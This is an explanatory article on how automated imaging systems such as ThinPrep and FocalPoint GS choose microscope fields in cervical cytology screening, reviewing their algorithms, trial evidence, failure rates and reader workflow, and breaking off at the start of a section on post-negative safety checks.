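# Machine-selected fields of view in cervical cytology screening

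## How cervical slides are screened and how machines came to choose the fields

Cervical cytology screening is the search for abnormal cells in a sample from the cervix, the neck of the womb. It is done to find precancer, a change in the surface tissue that can become cancer over years if untreated. For decades a person examined the whole glass slide by eye under a microscope. In many laboratories a computer now scans the slide and selects a small number of places on it, and a motorised microscope takes the human reader to each one. If the reader sees nothing abnormal in those places, they can report the slide as negative; otherwise they search the entire slide.

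Two systems work this way. The ThinPrep Imaging System, from Hologic, shows the reader 22 fields of view, each the circle of slide visible through the microscope at one position. FocalPoint GS, marketed by BD, shows 10. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* (Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani, 2011) puts a full slide at about 120 fields, so a reader who stops after 22 has seen less than a fifth of it. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough. The paper cites a large English trial in which guided reading, where the human starts from the machine's fields, was 8% less sensitive to precancer than manual reading, where the human searches the whole slide unaided. It also cites studies in which guided reading did better.

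### What the reader looks for, and who reads next

A Pap slide carries tens of thousands of cells, and nearly all of them may be normal even when the woman has precancer. A stain brings out the nucleus of each cell, and the person screening the slide looks for nuclei that are too large, too dark or too irregular. With field selection, a machine does most of the work of finding suspicious cells, which a person then judges.

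Most cervical slides show no abnormality. England screened 3.6 million women aged 25 to 64 in 2008–9, and about 6.7% of them received an abnormal result, according to *MAVARIC*, the report of the English trial (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011). National guidance limited a screener to five hours at the microscope in any 24, with a complete break at least every two hours.

If screening misses an abnormality, a later test may still catch it in time for treatment, because the disease develops slowly. About 30% of the most advanced precancers become invasive cancer within 30 years, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis* (Hou, Shen and colleagues, 2022). But at the time of the trial, English women under 50 waited three years for their next test, and older women waited five.

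In the United States, a cytotechnologist, a laboratory professional trained to read cells, reads each slide first. A pathologist, the doctor who makes diagnoses from cells and tissue, then reviews the slides that may be abnormal. Federal rules dating from 1988 require laboratories to rescreen a random share of the negative slides. Laboratories can report the other negative slides based on the cytotechnologist's reading alone.

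In the English programme, as Kitchener and colleagues describe it, a cytoscreener (the British name for the first reader) screened every slide. If the result was negative or the slide was inadequate, screening staff went over the whole slide again in a 90-second rapid review. Senior laboratory staff reviewed and reported suspected abnormalities. In both countries, more expert staff examine the slides that are called abnormal, while negative slides get a brief check or none. The final result therefore depends heavily on the first reading, and on how much of the slide the first reader saw.

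### Grades on the slide and disease in the tissue

Laboratories in the United States and many other countries report their findings in the categories of the Bethesda system. Manufacturers use the same vocabulary. Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information* (2021), for example, defines the purpose of the ThinPrep Imaging System by the Bethesda criteria. During the period of the main trials, British laboratories instead reported grades of dyskaryosis, meaning abnormality of the nucleus. The two scales roughly match.

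| Bethesda category | UK term | Meaning | Usual counterpart in tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| NILM | Negative | No precancer or cancer seen | None |
| ASCUS (also ASC-US) | Borderline | Squamous cells look atypical, significance uncertain | None fixed |
| ASC-H | No exact match | Atypical cells, high-grade change not excluded | None fixed |
| LSIL | Mild dyskaryosis | Low-grade squamous change | CIN1 |
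| HSIL | Moderate or severe dyskaryosis | High-grade squamous change | CIN2 or CIN3 |

Squamous cells are the flat cells that cover the outer part of the cervix. Abnormalities of the glandular cells, which line the canal, have separate categories. A plus sign means "or worse", so ASCUS+ covers every result from uncertain to cancer. The choice of cut-off matters when comparing methods, because a method may find more uncertain slides without finding more high-grade ones. High-grade results are also rarer. In the English trial, 3.6% of results were borderline, 2.4% were mild, and 1.22% were moderate or severe.

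All of these are judgements about loose cells, but cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) is a diagnosis made on tissue. A clinician examines the cervix through a colposcope, which magnifies it 5 to 40 times, and takes a biopsy from any suspicious area. A pathologist then grades the tissue from CIN1 to CIN3 by how much of the surface layer's thickness is abnormal. The English trial treated women with CIN2 or worse (CIN2+) and classed CIN1 as needing no treatment.

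An abnormal slide often does not lead to a biopsy finding of high-grade disease. Kitchener and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Lozano in which 84% of HSIL results from manual reading, and 83% from guided reading, led to a finding of CIN2+. For roughly one woman in six, a high-grade slide was not followed by a biopsy finding of high-grade disease. That proportion is much larger when low-grade slides are included. In the English trial, 4.7% of women went on to colposcopy and about 1.5% had CIN2+, around a third of those referred. A laboratory that reports more HSIL after buying a machine may therefore be finding more disease or only calling more slides abnormal, and biopsies are needed to tell which.

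### Sensitivity, specificity and relative sensitivity

Suppose 2,000 women have a slide read and 40 of them have CIN2+. Screeners reading manually call 32 of those 40 slides abnormal, so their sensitivity, the share of diseased cases called abnormal, is 80%. They call 1,862 of the 1,960 slides from women without CIN2+ normal, so their specificity is 95%. The other 98 slides are false alarms, which means that even with 95% specificity there are about three false alarms for every case found.

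If guided reading of the same slides finds 28 of the 40 cases, its sensitivity is 70%. Its relative sensitivity, the number of cases it finds divided by the number manual reading finds, is 28/32, or 0.875. The loss is 12.5% in relative terms and ten percentage points in absolute terms, and the two are easy to confuse.

Trials report relative sensitivity because researchers seldom know the total number of cases, which is 40 in this example. Women with a negative slide return to routine recall without a biopsy, so disease that both readings miss isn't counted. If the 28 cases found by guided reading include two that manual reading missed, the two methods together find 34 of the 40 cases. Measured against those 34, manual reading appears to have a sensitivity of 94% and guided reading 82%. Both figures are too high, but the ratio between them is still 0.875.

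Screeners in the English trial read 48,271 slides both ways. The relative sensitivity for CIN2+ was 0.92, which is the 8% loss that Khalbuss and colleagues cite. Kitchener and colleagues give the absolute loss as 6.3%. Each method can find cases that the other misses, as the two extra guided cases in the example show, but the ratio measures only the net difference and not the number of such cases.

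### Why liquid-based slides suited machines

To make a conventional slide, the person taking the sample wipes a spatula across the glass and fixes the smear on the spot. The cells lie unevenly, and blood or mucus can hide them. In liquid-based cytology, the sample goes into a fluid containing fixative, and a laboratory machine makes the slide later. Hologic's ThinPrep process filters the cells onto the glass. BD's SurePath process first enriches the sample, removing much of the unwanted material. Both processes produce cleaner, more even preparations. Khalbuss and colleagues point out that the cells also sit in a relatively small, uniformly stained area, which is easier to image well.

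The British health service also switched because the new method meant that far fewer women had to come back for a repeat test. In an English pilot in 2001–3, the share of slides too poor to report fell from 7–8% to about 1%. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence, which advises the service on cost-effectiveness, recommended the method, and laboratories across the UK adopted it between 2003 and 2008. They could then add automation using slides they were already making. The leftover fluid could also be tested for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer, and some programmes now run that test first.

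The first screening machines read conventional smears, and FocalPoint GS still accepts them. According to BD's *Cervical Cytology Instruments*, it selects up to 10 fields on a SurePath slide and up to 15 on a conventional one. This may be because abnormal cells are harder to single out on an untidy slide, or because a smear covers a larger area. The ThinPrep Imaging System avoids the problem of untidy smears by reading only ThinPrep slides coloured with its own stain.

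### From second check to guided reading

The earliest commercial machines examined slides after a person had read them. Hou and colleagues date the first, PAPNET, to 1992 and say it was approved for rescreening slides that cytologists had already judged negative. If PAPNET overlooked an abnormal cell, the patient was no worse off than she would have been without it. A second machine of the 1990s, the AutoPap 300 QC (short for "quality control"), also worked on conventional slides.

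NeoPath, the maker of AutoPap, merged with its rival AutoCyte to form TriPath Imaging, which replaced the quality-control machine with the AutoPap Primary Screening System, later renamed FocalPoint. The new system used the computer at the start of screening. A 2003 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) document, reproduced in Innolitics' *ThinPrep (R) Imaging System*, describes how it worked. FocalPoint set aside up to 25% of slides as needing no further review. Cytotechnologists read the rest by manual microscopy, and the machine chose up to 15% of the reviewed slides for a second screening. The software therefore chose which slides people read, but did not yet choose which parts of each slide they looked at.

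That step came with Cytyc's ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved on 6 June 2003. Cytyc is now part of Hologic. One unit photographs the slide and stores the coordinates of the cells of interest, and a second unit, a microscope with a motorised stage, brings those positions into view. According to Hologic's current brochure, *The ThinPrep Integrated Imager* (2022), the stored positions are those of the 22 largest and darkest objects. A person still examines every slide, but need not look at most of the glass on a normal one. The only risk to patients listed in the FDA document is indirect. The machine might fail to select the most significant fields, and a reader could then call a diseased slide normal, which would delay diagnosis or treatment.

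FocalPoint gained its own field guidance five years later, as CancerNetwork's *FDA Approves New Imaging System to Enhance Cervical Cancer Detection* (2008) reported that December. The new version, FocalPoint GS, kept the ranking of slides and added the 10 fields, so it can remove low-risk slides from human review and limit how much of the remaining slides people examine.

BD presented the system as an answer to human error. Health Imaging's *FDA grants PMA for BD FocalPoint GS Imaging System* attributes one-third of false-negative Pap smears to screening and interpretive errors. Many of the others occur because the sample did not pick up any abnormal cells, which no method of reading the slide can correct. Even when the slide does contain abnormal cells, directing the reader to one helps only if the reader recognises it.

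### The two systems in 2026

Laboratories can still obtain FocalPoint GS. BD combined its diagnostics division with Waters Corporation on 9 February 2026 (BD, 2026). In a notice to customers, BD (2026) promised that the products on offer would not change and said that it would remain the legal manufacturer until the regulatory transfers were complete. BD has a current product page for the system in the United States and offers it on its regional site for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, though its European status is less clear. A BD sales sheet (2022) described it as bearing the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union, but in March of the same year BD (2022) removed the mark from the user's manual. Hologic continues to publish operating information for the ThinPrep Imaging System. When the FDA approved a compact version for smaller laboratories in 2018, most ThinPrep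 tests were going through high-volume laboratories that used the original system, according to Hologic's *FDA Approval of ThinPrep Integrated Imager Expands Automated Imaging for Pap Testing*. Imaging Technology News reported that the compact version had already been approved in Europe. Hologic now also sells Genius, which replaces the view through the microscope with digital images and an AI algorithm. Genius reached Europe, Australia and New Zealand before it was cleared in the United States, as reported in MLO's *Hologic announces FDA-cleared digital cytology system* (2024). Catalogues and approvals show where laboratories can buy these machines, but they are poor evidence of how many laboratories still use FocalPoint GS or the ThinPrep Imaging System.

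## How the machine chooses which fields to show

A location error is a miss that happens because the machine did not select a field containing the abnormal cells. The ThinPrep Imaging System selects fields by looking for the largest and darkest nuclei on a slide. FocalPoint GS uses software trained on examples of normal and abnormal cells, and it scores whole slides as well as places on them.

### The ThinPrep Imaging System

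A machine that selects by darkness needs every slide to be stained in the same way. Cytyc's *ThinPrep Imaging System*, the labelling for the US product, therefore requires ThinPrep Stain, which colours cells more darkly than conventional stains do. Kitchener and colleagues report that before the English trial began, the Manchester laboratory tested the stain on 100 samples, a quarter of them abnormal, and found no significant difference from its routine stain. The laboratory then used it on every ThinPrep slide it received, so that screeners could not tell from the colour which slides were in the trial.

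Each slide also has printed reference marks, called fiducial marks, so the scanner and the reader's microscope can measure positions from the same points.

The scanner holds 250 slides and takes up to three minutes to process each one, according to CLP's *ThinPrep Imaging Follows ThinPrep Pap to Market*. It reads the slide's identification number and then photographs the cells piece by piece. *Method and system for processing an image of a biological specimen*, a patent from the same company, describes a stage that moves about 2,400 times per slide and stops for one image each time, which gives roughly 20 images for each of the slide's 120 fields.

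The software then looks for nuclei. It measures the nucleus-like blobs and clusters in each image, discards debris, blood and mucus, and ranks the remaining cells by size and darkness. The United States District Court in Massachusetts described this step in *Cytyc Corporation v. TriPath Imaging, Inc* (2007), a patent dispute between the makers of the two systems.

In the Cytyc patent application *Systems and methods for enhanced cytological specimen review*, D'Errico, Linder and colleagues (2007) explain that the commercial machine of the time ranked single cells by the integrated optical density of the nucleus, and clusters by their average optical density. The optical density of a point is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of light going in to light coming out. A point that lets through a tenth of the light has a density of 1, and one that lets through half has a density of about 0.3.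 The integrated density of a nucleus is the sum of the densities at all its points, which equals its average density multiplied by its area.

Suppose a normal nucleus covers 200 pixels with an average density of 0.4, and an abnormal one covers 400 pixels with an average density of 0.3. Their integrated densities are 80 and 120, so the abnormal nucleus ranks higher even though it is paler. Integrated density would work badly for clusters, because thirty of those normal nuclei packed together would score 2,400 and outrank any single abnormal cell. Average density doesn't grow with the number of cells, which is probably why the software uses it for clusters.

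The 22 selected fields contain the highest-ranking single cells and clusters. Because the software ranks objects only against others on the same slide, a slide from a healthy woman also yields 22 fields, showing her largest and darkest normal nuclei. An abnormal cell gets into the selection only if it outranks enough of the other objects on its slide. The software would therefore be most likely to leave out a small, pale abnormal nucleus on a slide full of dark normal ones.

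The machine shows 22 fields for every slide. In a patent application, D'Errico and colleagues proposed varying this number so that the reader would see more fields when measurements of the whole specimen indicated a higher risk. Those measurements included the amount of blood and the share of unusually dense nuclei. The application never became a US patent.

Finally, the computer stores the x and y coordinates of the 22 fields and uses a version of the travelling-salesman algorithm to plan a short route between them. The reader's microscope later downloads the coordinates and follows the route. The reader therefore sees the fields in geographic order, as the physician James Linder explained in a trade magazine, and the most suspicious cell on the slide may appear at any point in the sequence.

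Much of the algorithm remains proprietary. The labelling says only that it "considers cellular features and nuclear darkness". It gives no formula, no rule for distinguishing a nucleus from debris, and no number for how many of the 22 fields are allocated to clusters. The fuller accounts in the court ruling and the patent application date from 2007, and the software may have changed since. Hologic's 2022 brochure still lists size and darkness as the criteria, so the basic principle appears unchanged.

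### FocalPoint GS

FocalPoint GS scans each slide through a low-power (4×) and a higher-power (20×) objective. According to BD, the software analyses more than 100 features of the objects it finds, using separate algorithms for squamous and glandular cells. It scores the slide and lists up to 10 fields most likely to contain abnormal cells.

A 1998 patent from NeoPath, the maker of AutoPap, shows how such a machine can decide where to look closely. Kuan, Lee and colleagues, in *Field prioritization apparatus and method*, divide every low-power image into a grid of five by five zones, each the size of one high-power image. The software then works through three steps:

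- It separates objects from background. It makes a blurred copy of the image and takes the difference between the copy and the original, which removes gradual shading and leaves small, sharp objects such as nuclei. It then sets a brightness threshold for each part of the image.
- It measures the size, shape, texture and optical density of the objects and how they are arranged. Cells are tiny at this magnification, so the measurements are imprecise, and the software also uses features of the surrounding image.
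- It ranks each zone from 0 to 10 for the likelihood that it contains precancerous squamous cells, using classifiers that NeoPath trained on thousands of examples. A second rank covers groups of normal cells from the cervical canal.

In this patent, the machine scans zones at high power in order of their low-power ranking. It skips zones that rank zero and those that are blank, too dense to analyse or inside an air bubble. A cell in a skipped zone cannot be selected, however abnormal it is. The 10 fields the reader sees need not be the 10 zones that ranked highest at low power.

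Other patents cover later stages. *Apparatus for automated identification of thick cell groupings on a biological specimen* describes rules for deciding whether a thick clump of cells is potentially abnormal. The rules include simple thresholds, decision trees and linear combinations of features, all built from training data. *Interactive method and apparatus for sorting biological specimens* (Lee, Nelson and Youngmann, 2001) describes a process that sorts specimens by score and selects a field for a person to review. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, traces the approach to the AutoPap 300 QC of 1995, whose developers used annotated cells to build algorithms that scored both slides and single fields.

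The patents therefore describe FocalPoint's methods in more detail than Cytyc's labelling describes ThinPrep's. The current product may work differently, because a company can patent one design and sell another. CancerNetwork's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap Primary Pap Smear Screening* called the technology proprietary when the system won approval. Because ThinPrep favours large, dark nuclei, an outsider can guess which cells it will tend to pass over. Mistakes are much harder to predict in the patented FocalPoint design, which uses more than 100 features and trained classifiers.

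### Ranking slides into five risk groups

FocalPoint GS assigns a slide to a risk group by its rank within a batch, called a print set, rather than directly by its score. The machine ranks the slides in the batch by score and divides them into five groups, or quintiles, with quintile 1 having the highest probability of abnormality. In the English trial, the laboratory could print the results only after the machine had processed 120 slides. A batch of that size would give 24 slides per quintile if the machine set none aside as No Further Review.

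A slide's quintile therefore depends on the other slides in its batch. The same score could put a slide in quintile 1 in a batch from healthy women and in quintile 3 in a batch from women attending a clinic for earlier abnormalities. The reader at the microscope can see the quintile along with the fields.

Kitchener and colleagues summarise several studies of the ranking. In one of them, Vassilakos and colleagues ran 8,688 liquid-based slides through AutoPap and compared its ranking with the results of manual reading.

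| Risk group | Share of LSIL slides | Share of HSIL slides |
|---|---|---|
| Quintile 1 (highest risk) | 47.4% | 85.2% |
| Quintile 2 | 20.8% | 12.7% |
| Quintile 3 | 10.6% | 2.1% |
| Quintile 4 | 10.1% | 0% |
| Quintile 5 | 5.3% | 0% |
| No Further Review | 5.8% | 0% |

High-grade slides cluster strongly at the top, while low-grade slides are spread through every group. Parker and colleagues found a weaker concentration in a TriPath-sponsored study of 1,275 slides, which included extra abnormal ones. Quintile 1 held 58% of the slides graded HSIL or worse, and the top two quintiles held 83%. The Vassilakos study used manual reading as its standard, so a slide whose abnormality the readers missed would have counted as normal.

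The software could correctly put a slide in quintile 1 and still send the reader to the wrong 10 places on it. Two Italian studies in the same summary tested the locations more directly, both on conventional smears. Ronco and colleagues had a cytotechnologist reread 481 slides several months after the first reading, using AutoPap's maps of suspicious locations. With the maps, the cytotechnologist selected every slide with a low-grade or high-grade lesion and 80% of the ASCUS slides. Passamonti and colleagues processed 37,306 smears on FocalPoint, and readers who examined the fields sent 97% of slides with HSIL or worse, and 98% of LSIL slides, to full review. These figures combine the machine's choice with the reader's judgement, and they may not apply to liquid-based slides. In the United States and Canada, BD does not allow readers to screen conventional smears by selected fields.

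### How well would random selection do?

The value of a selection method depends on how much better it does than chance. Suppose a slide has 120 fields, *k* of them contain abnormal cells, and a machine picks 22 at random. The probability that all 22 are normal is

C(120 − *k*, 22) / C(120, 22),

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. With one abnormal field this is simply 98/120, or 82%. With five it is (98 × 97 × 96 × 95 × 94) / (120 × 119 × 118 × 117 × 116), or 36%.

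| Fields with abnormal cells | Chance of missing all of them with 22 random fields | Chance of missing all of them with 10 random fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 92% |
| 5 | 36% | 64% |
| 10 | 12% | 40% |
| 20 | 1% | 15% |

The last column also assumes 120 fields, though a SurePath slide may have a different number. Random selection does very badly when abnormal cells are confined to one or two fields, and quite well when they are scattered widely. Slides with few abnormal cells are therefore a better test of a selection method. On slides with abnormal cells in 20 fields, a good method of selecting 22 fields would hardly outperform random selection.

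### The study of 33 cancer slides

Cytyc's labelling includes a small study that isolates the machine's choice of fields better than an ordinary screening trial can. A cytopathologist first searched 33 slides in full and counted the cancer cells on each. Some had only 5 to 20. The slides then went through the ThinPrep Imaging System, and cytotechnologists were allowed to look only at the 22 fields it selected on each slide, where they recorded every abnormal cell they saw. The same cytopathologist later examined those fields without access to the original counts.

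The cytotechnologists found abnormal cells in the selected fields of all 33 slides. They did not always recognise the cells as cancer, and placed some slides in less severe categories such as HSIL or ASCUS. In practice, any of these findings would have led to a full review. The cytopathologist graded every slide as cancer, HSIL or atypical glandular cells.

The comparison with chance depends on how widely the abnormal cells were spread. If every slide had them in five fields, random selection would be expected to miss about 12 of the 33 slides, with about a one in two million chance of missing none. If every slide had them in 20 fields, random selection would miss none 68% of the time. The slides with 5 to 20 cancer cells may have been an easier test than they appear, because the cytopathologist did not have to record precancerous cells in the first search. A slide with six cancer cells may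 also have had many precancerous cells, and showing any of them would have counted as a success for the machine.

The sample is also small. A machine that misses 8.7% of such slides would still have a 1 in 20 chance of missing none in a sample of 33, so the result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9%.

All 33 slides contained cancer, and the study had no separate group of precancer slides. A high-grade precancer may shed fewer abnormal cells, or less conspicuous ones. Cytyc nevertheless concluded that the system will "accurately lead to a full manual slide review" for cancer and its precursors. The results support this claim for cancer, within the limits of a small sample, but provide much less evidence for precursors.

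### A comparison with deep learning

Both commercial systems predate deep learning, in which a neural network learns useful features from images instead of using features engineers chose. *Robust whole slide image analysis for cervical cancer screening using deep learning* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared a deep-learning selector with the ThinPrep Imaging System.

Like the older machines, Cheng and colleagues' system searches first at low resolution and then at high resolution. One network scans the slide for suspicious areas, and a second examines those areas and gives each a probability of being abnormal. The system presents the areas with the highest probabilities. The researchers trained and tested it on 3,545 slides from five hospitals, on which pathologists had marked 79,911 abnormal cells. The slides came from five kinds of scanner and varied in colour, because the researchers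 wanted a system that, unlike ThinPrep, would not depend on a single stain.

A hospital in Hubei, China, prepared slides from 58 women with positive results and ran them through the ThinPrep Imaging System, which chose 22 fields on each. The researchers rescanned the same slides and had their own deep-learning system pick 20 regions. Three cytopathologists judged both sets, and the deep-learning system had the higher true positive rate, meaning a larger share of its selections contained abnormal cells.

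This is weaker evidence of fewer missed cases than it may appear, because a reader needs only one abnormal field to start a full review. A machine that shows 5 abnormal fields out of 22 protects the patient as well as one that shows 18, provided the reader recognises the abnormality. The selections also differed greatly in size, as the deep-learning regions were squares about 60 micrometres across, far smaller than a microscope field. Because every slide was positive, the comparison did not show how many false alarms either selection would cause on normal slides.

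The same paper gives more direct evidence on missed cases from 447 positive slides that the system had not trained on. The three pathologists judged an average of 88.5% of its top 10 choices to be abnormal, with individual figures ranging from 80.6% to 96.8%. When the researchers settled disagreements by vote, every slide had at least one abnormal cell among the selections. By the calculation used for the 33 cancer slides, no misses in 447 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.7%. However, pathologists had already recognised these slides as positive, so the figure doesn't cover abnormalities that people overlook.

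### Slides the machines cannot read

Neither system can select fields on every slide. In the US trial of the ThinPrep Imaging System, 732 of 10,359 slides (7.1%) failed, most often because of air bubbles. Others were out of focus, had too many or too few cells, or had an identification number the scanner couldn't read. Some failed because of handling errors, such as putting two slides in one slot or loading a slide the machine had already imaged.

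The English trial had worse problems at the start. Between February and June 2006, the ThinPrep system failed on 81 of its first 205 slides, or 40%, and FocalPoint GS failed on 14%. Kitchener and colleagues attribute the early ThinPrep failures to a fault in the review microscope, which Hologic corrected. From July 2007, both systems had the same failure rate, 2.93%. The researchers broke down the causes for one month, March 2008.

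| Cause | ThinPrep Imaging System (2,950 slides) | FocalPoint GS (2,037 slides) |
|---|---|---|
| Too few cells, or (FocalPoint) cells at different depths | 5 | 7 |
| Cells too thick or clumped | 14 | 2 |
| Cells too similar to one another | – | 10 |
| Poor staining or bubbles | 18 | 6 |
| Dirt or flecks of paint | 24 | – |
| Unreadable slide number | 2 | 21 |
| Unspecified | – | 3 |
| Total | 63 (2.1%) | 49 (2.4%) |

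Some of the paint came from the reference marks that the ThinPrep system needs. More than half of the failures on each machine were technical, and better slide preparation or clearer labels could have prevented many of them. Other failures reflect the patient's biology. FocalPoint GS needs a variety of cells for reference, so it can fail on atrophic samples, in which the cells all look alike. Atrophy is common after the menopause, so these failures will be more common in older women.

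A failed slide goes to a person for a full manual reading, unless staff can correct the fault and run it again. The failure causes a delay, but it does not make the patient's reading less thorough. Accepting a poor slide and selecting fields from bad images would be more dangerous. The Massachusetts court's ruling describes a TriPath patent intended to prevent this. Under the patent, a slide must pass 13 tests for errors in collection, preparation, handling and processing before the machine's results count as reliable.

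In the English trial, 1,721 of the 48,271 slides due for both manual and guided reading, or 3.6%, failed on the machine. Kitchener and colleagues entered the manual result as the guided result for these slides, since a working laboratory would have read them manually. The two results were therefore identical for these slides, so the trial slightly understates any difference between guided and manual reading on the slides the machines could process.

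## What the reader does with the fields and what triggers a full review

The reader decides whether any cell in the machine-selected fields is abnormal, and that decision determines how much more of the slide the reader examines. Hologic's *ThinPrep Imaging System Review Scope Operator's Manual* (2021) sets out the steps for a ThinPrep slide.

### One slide on the ThinPrep microscope

In the first stage, called Autolocate, the microscope moves the slide to one field after another. The reader presses a button to move to the next or previous field, and can switch between 10× and 40× magnification. If a cell looks abnormal, the reader presses another button to mark it, and the computer stores the position. One slide can have up to 30 marks.

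If the reader has marked nothing by the end of the last field, they can report the slide as negative. If they have marked at least one place, the microscope shows them the whole cell spot, the circle of glass that holds the sample, in a second stage that Hologic calls Autoscan. The slide moves along a fixed path, from side to side or up and down, while the reader watches, adjusts the speed, pauses and adds marks. At the end, a pen built into the microscope dots the marked places with ink so that a pathologist can find them.

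After seeing the whole spot, the reader may decide that the marked cell was only inflamed and does not warrant an abnormal result, or may find something worse elsewhere and raise the grade.

### How FocalPoint GS differs

On FocalPoint GS, the reader moves through up to 10 fields with a mouse, a foot pedal or buttons on the screen. The monitor shows black-and-white pictures of the cells the machine picked. BD intends these only for checking that the slide is positioned correctly, so the reader still judges the cells through the microscope.

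The reader either looks only at the fields, goes on to the full slide after seeing something abnormal in a field, or goes straight to the full slide when the system has no fields to show.

The main difference for the reader is that FocalPoint ranks slides by risk, while the ThinPrep Imaging System gives no score for the slide as a whole. A FocalPoint reader who sees 10 normal fields on a slide in the highest-risk group therefore has some reason to doubt that the slide is normal. A ThinPrep reader who sees 22 normal fields gets no such warning.

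### A trigger that works in one direction

Suppose two slides each have a cluster of high-grade cells outside the selected fields, and the clusters are equally easy to recognise. On the first slide, one field contains a few mildly abnormal cells. The reader marks them, searches the whole slide and will probably find the cluster. On the second slide, all the fields look normal, so the reader reports it as negative without seeing the cluster.

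The reader reviews the full slide only if cells in the selected fields look abnormal. This review can find abnormal cells outside the fields and correct a false alarm or an underestimated grade, but it cannot correct a miss, because a slide whose fields look normal does not get a full review.

The mildly abnormal cells on the first slide are a common kind of clue, to judge by a small study in Hologic's *ThinPrep Integrated Imager Instructions for Use* (2021). The Integrated Imager is the compact version of the system, and Hologic compared it with the original on 260 slides whose diagnoses a panel had already agreed. Three cytotechnologists looked only at the 22 fields and recorded the worst abnormality they saw. These are the results for the original system, leaving out glandular abnormalities:

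| Agreed diagnosis | Slides with any field called abnormal | Slides with a field called that grade or worse | Median number of abnormal fields, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 30% | – | 0 |
| ASCUS | 75.9% | 75.9% | 6 |
| LSIL | 97.3% | 93.2% | 14 |
| ASC-H | 93.3% | 86.7% | 11.5 |
| HSIL | 98.0% | 77.3% | 20 |
| Cancer | 100% | 46.7% | 22 |

Readers saw something abnormal on 98% of HSIL slides but recognised it as HSIL or worse on only 77%. On about a fifth of the slides, then, the fields would have led to a full review without revealing how serious the abnormality was. To trigger a full review, the fields only need to show something the reader will mark, even if it isn't the worst cells on the slide.

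The figures probably overstate how well readers would do in routine work. The readers called a field abnormal on 30% of the negative slides, so they were quick to mark fields as abnormal. They also examined the same slides several times, so the percentages come from fewer separate cases than readings.

### May a reader leave the fields without a trigger?

For the ThinPrep system, Hologic tells readers to use Autoscan "as required or desired" and says manual review is always available. Linder likewise wrote that laboratory staff can screen any slide manually at any time, and that an abnormality seen in the 22 fields "or elsewhere" should lead to a full screen.

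A careful reader might use this freedom to look beyond the fields when a woman has had an abnormal test before, or when the fields look odd without being clearly abnormal. In the workload formula of Hologic (2021), a slide read by its fields alone counts as half a slide, and one that also gets a full review counts as one and a half. A full review on a hunch therefore triples the slide's counted workload, and the reader usually finds nothing. Kitchener and colleagues describe the screeners in their trial as restricted to the 10 or 22 fields, so the trial provides little evidence about what readers would find if they searched outside them more often.

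### How often readers go on to a full review

The most direct figures come from a timing study of the compact machine, which Hologic also reported. Three cytotechnologists each spent three days reading slides that the machine scanned one at a time, and three more days reading slides it had scanned in advance as a batch. About 10% of the slides were abnormal.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Overall |
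|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned one at a time | 16% | 35% | 19% | 24% |
| Scanned in advance | 14% | 32% | 21% | 22% |

Even if the readers sent every abnormal slide to full review, more than half of their full reviews were of normal slides. Reader 2 went to full review about twice as often as Reader 1, with little benefit. Both agreed with the panel on nearly all the abnormal slides, but Reader 2 agreed on only 76% to 79% of the normal ones, compared with 96% to 97% for Reader 1. Three readers are too few to give a typical rate of full review, but their results show that what triggers one depends heavily on the reader.

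Routine laboratories rarely publish the share of slides they review in full, but their results give a minimum, since every slide reported as abnormal after guided reading should have had a full review. In the US trial of the original system, 767 of 9,550 slides (8%) were abnormal on guided reading, by a count from Hologic's tables. *Introduction of the Thin Prep Imaging System (TIS)* (Chivukula, Saad and colleagues, 2007) describes a hospital laboratory in Pittsburgh that reported some grade of abnormality on about 14.5% of the 104,457 slides it imaged in its first year with the system. The full-review rates must have been higher, because some full reviews end in a negative report. A rate of 15% to 25% is plausible for a laboratory like Pittsburgh's, and a lower rate is plausible for a population with fewer abnormal slides.

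### A simple model of detection

For guided reading to detect an abnormal slide, three things have to go right. The selected fields must contain abnormal cells, the reader must flag them, and the full review must confirm the abnormality. The chance of detection is

P = L × R × F,

where

- L is the chance that the fields contain abnormal cells,
- R is the chance that the reader flags them, given that they are there,
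- F is the chance that the full review confirms the abnormality, given that the reader flagged it.

If L = 0.98, R = 0.90 and F = 0.97, the proportion of abnormal slides detected is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.856. These values are illustrative and do not come from a trial. Out of 1,000 abnormal slides, the machine fails to show abnormal cells on 20, the reader passes over them on another 98, and about 26 are wrongly dismissed at full review. The remaining 856 are detected.

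| Change | Chance of detection | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | – |
| Perfect selection (L = 1) | 87.3% | 1.7 points |
| Better recognition (R = 0.95) | 90.3% | 4.8 points |
| Perfect full review (F = 1) | 88.2% | 2.6 points |

Halving the reader's misses gains almost three times as much as eliminating the machine's. This result depends on the chosen values, because improving the weakest of the three factors always helps most. If L were 0.90 and R were 0.98, better selection would help more. The English trial suggests that the reader is the weaker factor, because most of the misses its reviewers could classify were failures to recognise cells in the fields.

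Hologic's study of the 260 slides gives a rough measure of L × R, because a reader can call a field abnormal only if the machine has shown it. The product was 0.98 for HSIL, so neither kind of error was common, and about 0.76 for ASCUS. The study can't be used to separate L from R, because a reader who flags nothing on an ASCUS slide may have been shown no atypical cells, or may have seen them and thought them normal.

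The two factors also tend to fall together, because slides with few abnormal cells are harder for both the machine and the reader. Suppose a reader has a 50% chance of recognising the abnormality in each abnormal field, independently of the others. R is then 50% if one of the 22 fields is abnormal and 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, if four are.

For that reason, the estimated gain of 1.7 points from perfect selection is probably too high. The 20 additional slides on which perfect selection would show readers abnormal cells would mostly have very few such cells, and readers would miss more than 10% of those slides. If readers flagged only half of the 20, the gain would be about one point.

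The model describes only the first reading. It leaves out searches of a slide that a reader makes without a trigger, and any check the laboratory makes after a negative reading.

### Safety nets after a negative reading

A second look at the same fields could catch a reader's lapse of attention, but only a check of the whole slide can also catch a location error.

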